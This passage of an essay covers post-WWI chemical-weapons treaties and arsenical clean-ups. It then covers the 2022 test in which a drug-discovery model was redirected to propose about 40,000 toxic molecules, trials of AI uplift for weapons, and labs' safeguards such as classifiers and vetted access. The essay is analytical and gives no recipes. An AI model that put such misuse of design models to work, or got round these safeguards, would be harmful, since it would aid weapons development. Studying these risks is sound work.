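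These benefits shouldn't all be credited to lewisite, because people had been suffering from arsenic and mercury poisoning long before 1918, and somebody might have found an antidote without a war gas to prompt the search. But the Oxford group could hardly have designed a treatment for lewisite without knowing what it was. Britain might have got that information privately from its American ally, but after 1921 any British chemist could read it in a library.

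## Treaties and clean-up after the weapons had been used

In January and February 1919 Harold Hartley, the British gas officer who had traced mustard gas in 1917, led the first Allied inspection of German chemical factories. He concluded that other countries would have to regard every chemical factory as "a potential arsenal" and that they could not let Germany dominate parts of the industry again.

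If Hartley was right, the usual way of disarming an enemy, closing its arms factories, would not work for chemical weapons. Closing a shell factory stopped only the production of shells, but closing the German dye works would also have cut off dyes and medicines that the Allied countries wanted. Leaving the works open would have left Germany with the plant and chemists to make gas. Inspectors who found a dye maker producing phosgene could not have concluded that it was for weapons, because the company also had a peaceful reason to make it.

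Hartley's phrase is a slight exaggeration. According to *Poison Gas Factories* (1921), the New Zealand newspaper *Press*'s summary of the mission's report, many of the ingredients of a new gas were hard to prepare, and only dye factories could make them quickly. This is consistent with Britain being slow to make mustard gas even though it had plenty of other chemical factories.

The report also suited British manufacturers, since it found that they needed considerable help to withstand German competition. In November 1920 an MP asked Winston Churchill, then war secretary, whether the mission had clearly established a close connection between dyes and toxic substances. Hansard (1920) records that Churchill said it had. The MP wanted the introduction published so that people would understand why Britain was developing a dye industry. Weeks later Parliament restricted imports of foreign dyes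 for ten years, so part of Britain's response to the potential arsenal in Germany was to protect a domestic industry that could also make chemical weapons.

### From Versailles to Geneva

Governments made four main agreements on gas after the war. The last column shows the time elapsed since the chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915, about two years before German artillery began to fire arsenicals.

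| Agreement | What it banned | Means of checking | Time since Ypres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles, June 1919 | Manufacture and import of war gases, in Germany only | Allied inspectors in Germany until 1927 | 4 years |
| Washington treaty, February 1922 | Use in war between the parties, but it never took effect | None | Nearly 7 years |
| Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | Use in war, but not possession | None | 10 years (nearly 13 when it took effect in 1928) |
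| Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | Development, production, possession and use | Declarations and international inspections | Nearly 78 years (82 when it took effect in 1997) |

The Versailles treaty treated the use of gas as already banned. Article 171, as reproduced in the online history *Disarmament*, stated that with gas "being prohibited", its manufacture and import were "strictly forbidden in Germany". The ban also covered "analogous liquids, materials or devices", so Germany could not evade it by replacing shells with cylinders. Article 172 required Germany to disclose how it had made its war gases, so the victors, who kept their own gas programmes, stood to gain German know-how from a disarmament clause. They also claimed a share of German dyes and drugs as reparations, which gave them a reason to keep open the dye and drug factories that could make gas.

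No comparable rule bound the victors. British forces used an arsenical irritant against the Bolsheviks in 1919, and Spain used gas against rebels in Morocco from 1921. According to The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), many European politicians disliked chemical weapons but felt they could not leave their countries unprepared.

In 1921 the United States invited the main naval powers to a conference in Washington. A subcommittee on gas reported in January 1922 that nobody could prohibit or supervise research into new gases, and that nobody could restrict their manufacture, because several had large and growing peacetime uses. Some members thought laws might limit the quantities made, but most disagreed. The subcommittee concluded that governments could ban gas attacks on cities but not on enemy forces.

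The subcommittee had good reason to doubt that governments could control manufacture, but this did not show that a ban on use was pointless, since a government can promise not to use a weapon it is able to make. The American delegation overruled its own experts, and on the day of the report its member Elihu Root proposed a general ban on use that borrowed the Versailles wording. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States signed the ban in February. The Canadian delegate, Sir Robert Borden, expected peacetime preparations to continue anyway, but The Trench reports that he did not think this should deter anyone from condemning the misuse of science.

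The treaty failed because it also contained rules on submarine warfare. France objected to those rules and refused to ratify the treaty, which could not take effect unless all five powers ratified it.

The question came up again in May 1925, at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade in Geneva. Theodore Burton, the leader of the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting war gases. The conference's military committee consulted scientists and rejected the idea because peacetime industries used all the necessary materials every day. A French professor, Mayer, saw "very little difference" between making medicines and making poisons for war. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University warned that factories could switch to war gases "almost overnight". During the war, hardly any factory outside Germany had been able to switch that quickly.

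An export ban would also have given an advantage to countries that could make their own gas. Turkey's delegate argued that others would then have to import it in self-defence. Several European governments in the 1920s thought it safer to sell gas technology to weaker states than to let one power have a near monopoly. Hungary suggested publishing every known method of protection, so that gas would no longer be worth using. Critics replied that this would admit that gas warfare might happen, and Hungary withdrew the proposal. Withdrawing it was probably a mistake, given how the troops at Ypres had suffered without masks.

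The delegates fell back on the Washington wording, added bacteriological warfare at Poland's request, and signed the result, the one-page Geneva Protocol, on 17 June. The protocol allows parties to develop, make and store chemical weapons, and it created no body to inspect factories or investigate alleged attacks. Many governments also reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first.

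The Geneva Protocol met opposition in the United States that the Washington treaty had not. The Senate had approved the Washington treaty 72 to 0, seven weeks after it was signed. It did not debate the protocol until about eighteen months after the signing, and by then veterans' groups, the American Chemical Society and supporters of the Chemical Warfare Service had organised against it. The debate ended without a vote, and the country did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Gas had been easy to renounce in 1899, but by 1926 an army branch and a profession were defending it. This is a serious disadvantage of waiting to restrict a weapon until after it is in use.

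Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, counts 147 parties and credits the protocol with limiting the use of chemical weapons. Some parties committed serious violations, including Italy, which used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq, which used it against Iran in the 1980s. The European powers did not use gas against one another in the Second World War, but they all had it and could expect retaliation. The share of independent states with an offensive gas programme was highest just before that war.

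### A definition by purpose, with lists for inspectors

Experts at the League spent the following years looking for a way to ban preparations for gas warfare without banning chemistry. Their solution, now called the general purpose criterion, appeared in full in the draft treaty for the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934. The conference failed, but the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted the idea.

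Under the Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. The same rule covers precursors, the chemicals used to make toxic ones. Chlorine at a waterworks is therefore legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if somebody releases it to hurt people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. Because the rule names no substances, it also covers poisons not yet invented.

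It is hard for inspectors to establish what a company intends to do with a toxic chemical. The test of quantity helps, because a company that stores far more of a poison than its trade could use has to explain the excess. But inspectors cannot check every toxic chemical in every factory, so they need to know where to look first.

The Convention therefore also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1, which includes lewisite, covers those with the highest risk and very little civilian use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which industry makes in large amounts, and Schedule 2 lies between them. Member states declare what they make, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors. It can also inspect some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian authority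 for the Convention.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans more than the chemicals on its schedules, though people often mistake these lists for the ban. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Neither chlorine nor Clark I is listed, but anyone who filled a shell with Clark I today would still break the Convention because they would intend to use it as a weapon.

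The Convention uses a general principle to decide what is forbidden and specific details to decide what to inspect. A chemist who invents a new poison may therefore escape routine inspection but is still bound by the ban. This combines the approaches that Crozier and his opponents had each wanted for bullets in 1899.

The inspections seem to have worked well for declared weapons. By July 2023 member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Inspections have worked less well against governments that hide weapons or use common chemicals, as the chlorine attacks in Syria showed.

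### Salisbury and the 2019 additions

The schedules did not change in the Convention's first two decades. On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. A second incident in nearby Amesbury that June killed one person. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

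Novichoks were publicly known by then. A former Soviet chemist had written about them, and the OPCW's scientific advisers had considered them in 2011. But *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the published accounts disagreed and that the advisers could not verify any of them. Much like Mahan in 1899, the advisers faced a plausible weapon without reliable evidence about it, but now the general ban already covered the weapon, whatever it turned out to be.

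After the Salisbury attack, the OPCW had samples of the chemical used. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposals. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia at first objected to the joint proposal but changed its position once the others accepted some of the chemicals it wanted to add. Member states adopted both sets in November 2019, nearly 21 months after the attack, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020).

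The Salisbury attack was already illegal before the additions. Chemistry World explains that the additions gave the OPCW the right to monitor who holds these chemicals, down to milligram quantities. Such monitoring might expose a careless or dishonest laboratory, but it would hardly stop a government prepared to lie about its stocks.

About ten weeks after the new lists took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok. The lists did not cover it, even though some entries describe whole families of molecules with no fixed number of members. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

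### What governments gained by waiting

The later treaties were better than the 1899 declaration, partly because their negotiators had more experience. They had seen gas released from cylinders as well as shells, and they knew which gases were also ordinary industrial products. When they tried to write an export ban, they discovered that it would not work. It is hard to see how anyone could have arrived at the general purpose criterion in 1899, before the problem it solves had come up.

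The late rules also placed few limits on civilian chemistry. Even the listed chemicals have legitimate medical, commercial and industrial uses, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's guidance to traders. A company can make thousands of tons of phosgene for plastics if it declares the output and admits inspectors. If the Allies had acted on Hartley's warning by closing every potential arsenal, they would have lost much of the next century's chemical industry.

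But learning explains only part of the delay. League of Nations (1932), a report on enforcing a ban, already discussed factory inspections and production statistics. Governments therefore had the main ideas in the Convention about 17 years after Ypres, but they took another 60 to agree on a treaty that used them. Rearmament, another world war and the Cold War took up most of that time. During those 60 years, Iraq attacked Iran with gas, and most of the world's lewisite was produced.

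### Arsenic in the ground

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments leave in place chemical weapons that were buried on their territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. This is practical, because digging up old shells can be more dangerous than leaving them, but it exempts much of what remains from the First World War.

Arsenicals are harder to clean up than chlorine, which disperses within hours. Fire or water can break down an arsenical, but arsenic is an element, so it remains in the residue, and most of its compounds are poisonous.

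In the 1920s contractors burned some 200,000 gas shells in a forest clearing near Verdun in France. Very little grows in the middle of the clearing, and soil samples from the site have contained as much as 17 per cent arsenic by weight. After the war the Belgian authorities dumped leftover German munitions on the Paardenmarkt, a sandbank close to the shore near Knokke-Heist. The usual estimate is 35,000 tonnes, but it is uncertain how much of that is gas shells. Sediment has since covered most of the munitions, and the government monitors the site but leaves them in place. Farmers in both countries still plough up shells every year.

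The best-documented clean-up is in Washington. When the war ended, staff at the army's research station at American University buried unwanted chemicals and munitions in pits, which was standard practice. The area became Spring Valley, an expensive suburb. The site covers about 660 acres and includes some 1,600 private properties, among them several embassies, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Spring Valley*.

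The waste was discovered in 1993 during new building work. A first survey found more than 1,900 anomalies that might be buried objects and picked out 840 for follow-up, according to a case study from FEMA, the US emergency agency. Arsenic was one of the main concerns, because lewisite leaves it behind when it breaks down. In 2001 the army sampled the soil of every property, using an arsenic limit of 20 parts per million. The worst soil at Verdun exceeds that limit several thousand times over. The last arsenic-contaminated soil was removed in 2012, The Eagle reported in *Army Corps removes soil with high arsenic levels* (2012).

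The worst burial pit was under a house at 4825 Glenbrook Road. Workers demolished the house and dug down to bedrock. By August 2021 they had dealt with 556 munition items, 23 of which contained chemical agents, along with 53 sealed glass containers of agent and 7,500 tons of contaminated soil (Mitchell, 2021, *Army Corps marks completion of remediation, restoration efforts*). The station did its wartime work in less than two years, but ProPublica's *Spring Valley* puts spending on cleaning up the whole site at $260 million, with another $16.1 million expected. That is about $160,000 for each private property.

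None of the treaties before 1993 would have prevented the problems at Spring Valley, which came from research and careless disposal. Those treaties dealt with the use of chemical weapons or with Germany. A rule against burying poisons beside a university would have imposed little burden in 1918. It would not have required anyone to predict which compound would make a good weapon, because the station's chemists already knew that what they were burying was poisonous.

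The clean-up has not made the whole area safe for every use. Dyer (2024), a local blogger, quotes an official five-year review which found that contaminants remain above the levels that would allow "unlimited use and unrestricted exposure".

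## The 2022 drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. It had built a generative model, a program that proposes new molecules, to suggest possible drugs. In 2021 its scientists tested how somebody might misuse the model, and it produced about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the program predicted that they would be more toxic than the publicly known agents. This result is another reason to think that no list of chemical weapons will ever be complete.

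An invitation to speak at a conference prompted the test. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run the conference, which is held every two years and covers how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes how speakers are confronted with the question "What harm could your research do?" In 2020 the company was invited to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery, and its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, devised the test for their talk.

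Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described the model in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us." They were vaguely aware of concerns about research on pathogens and toxic chemicals, but assumed these did not apply to them because they worked on computers. They called themselves naive for not having considered misuse, even during their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins.

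The danger was close to the company's ordinary work. Some drugs for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease act on the same target in the body as nerve agents, and the company had already used the model to look for such drugs. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said that the test "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The German dye makers had also needed new instructions more than new equipment, but nobody had asked them before the war what harm their laboratories could do.

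### What the authors published and what they withheld

Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They did not use the computer to narrow the list, and they did not make or test any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop. Once they could show that the threat was real, he said, "their obligation was not to push it any further".

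They also left details of the method out of the paper, though the journal's reviewers could see them. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recounts that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before the authors submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut more details. The process took five months, and the journal then accidentally published the paper before telling the authors.

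Unlike Julius Nieuwland's 1904 thesis, which described a poison without any thought of weapons, the 2022 paper described the danger and left out the method. The researchers could do this only because somebody had raised the question of misuse first. Leaving out the method probably gave little protection, because the model resembled readily available open-source software and its training data came from a public database. The researchers admitted that they could erase the molecules, but "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". A skilled programmer who had read that such a model was possible might well have worked out how to build one. An unskilled reader would have found this harder, and would also have had the most trouble making a molecule from the list.

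Most of the researchers' recommendations were mild. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) lists discussion at scientific conferences, statements of wider impact in funding applications, ethics training for students (especially in computing), and a hotline for reporting anyone who seemed to be developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.

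Two proposals concerned the release of models. One was a waiting list, so that developers could check people's credentials before giving them access to sensitive models, data or code. The other was to offer models through an online interface, so that people could use them without having a copy. Ekins thought such an interface could limit how many molecules a person generated and steer the results away from toxic ones. In 2023 the four researchers published a longer list of ten recommendations, which included regulating software in companies and universities.

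### Predicted molecules and real ones

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an Asimov Press essay by Chris Bassil, lists obstacles including stability, raw materials and manufacturing capacity. Bassil thought these helped explain why AI had not produced miracle medicines, and that they would probably delay new poisons too. Lewisite is a good historical example, since the US Army had a factory to make it and still greatly overestimated it.

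Nobody tested the predictions. The Japan Times (2022) pointed out that computers could not yet predict how new molecules would behave inside a human body. The program proposed known weapons, which suggests that it was searching in roughly the right area, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy on molecules that nobody had made. If only 1 per cent of the 40,000 were as toxic as predicted, the list would still contain 400 poisons, but it would not show which ones they were, and finding one would take about 100 syntheses and tests on average. In 1917, army-funded German researchers tested hundreds of arsenicals before choosing Clark I.

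Brackmann and colleagues also note, citing M. M. Blum's reply to the paper, "No chemical killer AI (yet)", that traditional agents are easier to use than new ones because the methods of making them are known and partly published. The model therefore seems to add little risk from somebody who only wants to kill people. It may add more from somebody who wants a poison that inspectors do not look for. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still ban a new agent, but the agent might not be on the lists that guide inspections. A government is the most likely to want such an agent, and it would already have its own chemists.

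*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, answers that the hazard is how easily people can redirect a model built for medicine, whether or not the particular molecules were toxic. The test did show that this is easy. But a tool that easily produces a useless list isn't very dangerous, so the argument depends on the predictions being fairly good or becoming so. They may well improve, because drug companies have strong reasons to want better ones.

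Other replies concern the practical obstacles. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of a weapon. The 2022 paper added that many companies make molecules to order and that this business is "poorly regulated, with few if any checks", so a person who could not make a poison might be able to buy it. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the need for equipment, controlled materials and tacit knowledge (skill gained from hands-on work) puts such weapons far beyond most non-state groups. It nevertheless warns against complacency, because even slightly reducing the difficulty could help an attacker and one test of these real-world checks found ways around them.

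Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology could readily help to develop weapons. Mahan argued much the same at The Hague in 1899, and the difficulty is the same. The most convincing demonstration would be for researchers to make one of the molecules and show that it worked, but then they would have a new chemical weapon. Researchers can now partly avoid this difficulty, as Mahan could not, because drug companies routinely make and test the harmless molecules that such programs propose. Their success rate gives some idea of how far to trust the predictions about harmful ones.

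### Whether the publicity did harm

When Ekins presented the results in Switzerland, "you could almost hear a pin drop", he told WRAL TechWire. The paper then went viral. Ekins says it led to a White House briefing, a phone call from the FBI, and talks to American defence researchers and to the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Newspapers and magazines around the world covered the story, often in alarming terms. Bassil complained of "doomsday headlines" and a lack of nuance in the press.

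People who had never thought of misusing drug-discovery software could now read that a small company had done it overnight. The US Army took a similar risk when it boasted about lewisite in 1919. The company had a better reason for publicity, because it wanted to alert other companies that had never considered the risk. A government with a weapons programme would hardly have needed a journal article to think of such misuse. The publicity is more worrying if it reached individuals or small groups, but they were also the least able to act on it. Nobody can measure the effect confidently, because anyone who took up the idea would be unlikely to say so.

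Ekins seems unsure about publication. In his slides, he says it got more people to engage with dual use, but he also asks whether it should have happened at all. He recommends that researchers weigh the benefits and risks before starting such work, and plan whether and how to share the results. He also worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

Warnings at earlier meetings in the same conference series held that 3D printing might let weapon-makers produce equipment that export controls were meant to deny them. Brackmann and colleagues reported in 2022 that the technology had not developed as first feared. A government that restricted every technology discussed at Spiez would have restricted 3D printers too, for little apparent gain.

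### The OPCW's response

The OPCW had followed AI for about a decade before the paper appeared, and became more active afterwards. In October 2024 it held a conference on AI in Rabat with the Moroccan government, which 190 people attended. A secretariat note, OPCW (2025), records that the conference discussed opportunities as well as risks, and stressed that developing countries should share in the benefits. In 2025 the director-general opened a session of the scientific advisory board by talking about AI. He called it a priority but encouraged the advisers to keep a broad perspective, according to the board's report of that May, OPCW (2025).

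A working group of 15 experts studied the subject throughout 2025. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March. The group took the Urbina study as evidence that some models, in some configurations, can reduce the expertise people need to find dangerous molecules. It also found that some companies offer chemical design tools with little or no check on who uses them.

The group's discussion of automated laboratories is relevant to the objection that a predicted molecule is not a real one. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The group cites a count of 15 organisations offering such services. A customer who used a cloud laboratory together with a design program could in principle have a molecule made without touching the materials. Governments that watch for suspicious purchases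 of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity.

This has not removed the obstacles yet. The group found automated laboratories mostly in advanced research settings, and a provider can refuse an order. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that most AI systems in science still automate a single task. But he expects them to become more integrated, and warns that they could connect scientific reasoning "directly to dangerous physical actions". If he is right, the gap between predicting a toxic molecule and making one will be less reassuring than it was in 2022.

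The working group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and therefore recommended measures that mostly depend on persuasion and would not oblige companies to do anything. The OPCW would keep a list of companies that sell chemical design tools, paying special attention to those that do not verify their users, and encourage them to adopt safeguards. It would also work with AI developers and scientific journals, and draw up warning signs of misuse for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries.

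Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process governments' declarations or train inspectors. One is to explore AI tools that would map the chemicals related to known weapons, so that the OPCW could prepare for threats missing from its lists. This resembles what Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did in 2021, but the OPCW would have a much better reason to continue, because the results could help inspectors recognise a new poison. The OPCW would also hold the sort of list the company decided not to refine, and would have to keep it from leaking.

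### Which chemical models to oversee

Alampara and colleagues propose oversight for only a narrow class of "advanced chemical models". There is a good case for keeping the class narrow, because chemists use AI to design medicines and avoid harmful substances, and software that finds safe drugs has to recognise dangerous ones. In the same review, they are doubtful about making models "unlearn" hazardous chemistry, because the danger depends on context. Bleach, for example, is an ordinary household product but becomes dangerous when mixed with certain other substances. A rule covering every program that contains information about poisons would be too broad, as a ban on arsenical research before 1910 would have been.

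For tools that design molecules or plan how to make them, the OPCW's working group suggested three safeguards, partly borrowed from proposals for biology. Providers could verify users before granting access to advanced functions, screen out requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test models for dangerous capabilities before release. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) adds that these tests must be specific to chemistry, since a general chatbot's good safety score may not carry over. It also recommends separating what a model can propose from what it has permission to carry out, so that laboratory equipment would act on a model's instructions only after independent checks approved them. Researchers could still explore ideas on a computer, but someone could also take a design to a laboratory with weaker checks.

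It is hard to decide which models belong in a narrow class. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran its test on a 2015 Mac. If "advanced" meant large or expensive to train, the rule would have excluded the model that prompted much of this discussion. A definition based on what a model can do might have included it, but someone would first have had to test software that the small company did not know was dangerous.

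## AI models restricted before misuse was seen

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce false news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own version in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

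OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 did little harm, but it is hard to tell whether it achieved anything. The caution may have discouraged misuse, or the model may have been too weak to be much use to anyone. The second seems more likely, given how much stronger today's models are. OpenAI was probably wrong about the danger of GPT-2, but it had tried out a procedure that developers would need later.

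### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability.

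Its evidence included a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. On average, those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent. The difference was large, but the groups were small and nobody had to carry out the plan.

Anthropic used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens, to stop Opus 4 from answering a limited class of questions about weapons. Everyone could still use the model for other purposes. Anthropic also tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal. When it tested similar classifiers a few months earlier, they raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by about 24 per cent.

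In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer to carry out tasks for its user. The trade publication R&D World notes that OpenAI classified the agent as high-capability in biology and added safeguards to match. That level applied to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and described the classification as a precaution.

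Most users would hardly notice Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and the companies could loosen them as soon as they had better evidence. Captain Mahan would have objected that neither company knew whether the danger was real, but his argument has less force against a precaution that is easy to reverse and imposes little on users.

Later results make the decision about Opus 4 look sensible. In September 2026, about 15 months after Opus 4, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) records the company's judgement that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A company that had waited until it was sure of the danger would have had to build its safeguards in a hurry, though this does not show that Opus 4 itself was dangerous.

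### What the trials with novices found

AI models have done well on written tests of hazardous knowledge for some time. Bengio and colleagues report that a 2025 OpenAI model beat 94 per cent of experts on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. They say it is very uncertain how much this ability raises the real risk, because an attacker also has to do physical work. Trials that compare novices with and without a model are better evidence of how much models help, but researchers have run only a few.

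The research organisation RAND ran an early trial with models from the summer of 2023. It assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 64 per cent of the time. But with only 15 teams, RAND could easily have missed anything short of a very large effect.

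In the most realistic trial, held in a laboratory between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks that resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The group with models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success.

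The trial produced a null result, but too few people finished in either group to rule out a worrying effect. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the completion rate with models had reached about 22 per cent, more than three times the rate without them. The models tested are also now out of date.

Novices gain much more from a model when the task is on a computer than in a laboratory. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took many hours. In results from 2026, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that manual skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025. It was also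 an obstacle in 1918, when James Conant's team, which had expert chemists and the army's money, needed months and a converted car factory to make lewisite in bulk.

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, studied all four kinds of weapon. For the chemical and biological parts, they recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group used only public tools, and another had a model from the start. A third planned with only public tools on the first day and improved its plans with the model on the second day. The researchers could therefore measure separately how much a model helps people write a plan and how much it helps them improve an existing one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

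In every field, the experts sometimes judged the instructions to be as good as a specialist's. But the researchers confirmed that the model gave materially more help than public tools only for radiological weapons. They did not confirm this for chemical weapons, the closest equivalent to the arsenicals. Even an excellent answer adds little if a determined reader could have found much the same thing elsewhere. Amazon tested the model before release, partly to decide which safeguards it needed, so the results do not describe the version the public later received.

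Anthropic's second threshold concerns experts more than novices. A model crosses it if it can in effect replace the rare talent needed to develop a new weapon. To test Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, the company gave specialists 16 hours to work with the model on difficult research problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the weaker Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

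Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews many of these documents, agreed but complained that the company had not said clearly what score would have changed its conclusion. The criticism is fair, because setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to reinterpret an awkward result later, but only if the limit is precise enough for others to check.

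### Vetted access to GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, on 16 April 2026. Only approved organisations could use it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), they had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have adequate safety oversight, and keep the model within a secure system used only by approved staff. Its first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

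A newer version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, followed in June. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates its biological and chemical capability as High, one level below Critical. OpenAI had given the same rating to GPT-5.5, the general model from which it developed GPT-Rosalind-5.5. On a test of practical laboratory work, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8. The newer model also did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on every risk test except a set of virology questions. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing, to do better still on some tests.

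Approved scientists therefore got a model that was somewhat better at biology, but the larger difference may have been that GPT-Rosalind would answer their questions. OpenAI had trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it still refused malicious ones. The company also left out the automatic blocking it used for its main models. Instead, it relied on checking customers beforehand, monitoring them afterwards and withdrawing access if necessary.

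Approving organisations avoids many false alarms, because a scientist's question about a dangerous virus looks much the same as an attacker's, and a classifier works mainly from the question. But an employee of an approved organisation might still misuse the model. OpenAI requires customers to guard against this but relies on them to do it well.

Vetting also delayed access for some legitimate scientists. At first only organisations in the United States could apply, and eligible ones elsewhere had to wait until 11 September, almost five months after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that an ordinary subscription does not include access. A large drug company can probably meet the security and oversight requirements more easily than a small laboratory can. OpenAI partly made up for this with a free add-on that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific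 tools and databases.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also offers access to US and allied government agencies for approved work in public health and biodefence. Such work could save many lives in an epidemic. But Fritz Haber's institute began its major expansion with work on gas masks, and within months it was also looking for new gases. Approving a government's defensive purpose is useful only if someone keeps checking how the government uses the model.

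### Fable and Mythos, one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and the same underlying model, as Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. If a user asked Fable 5 about certain sensitive subjects, a weaker model answered. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, and the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

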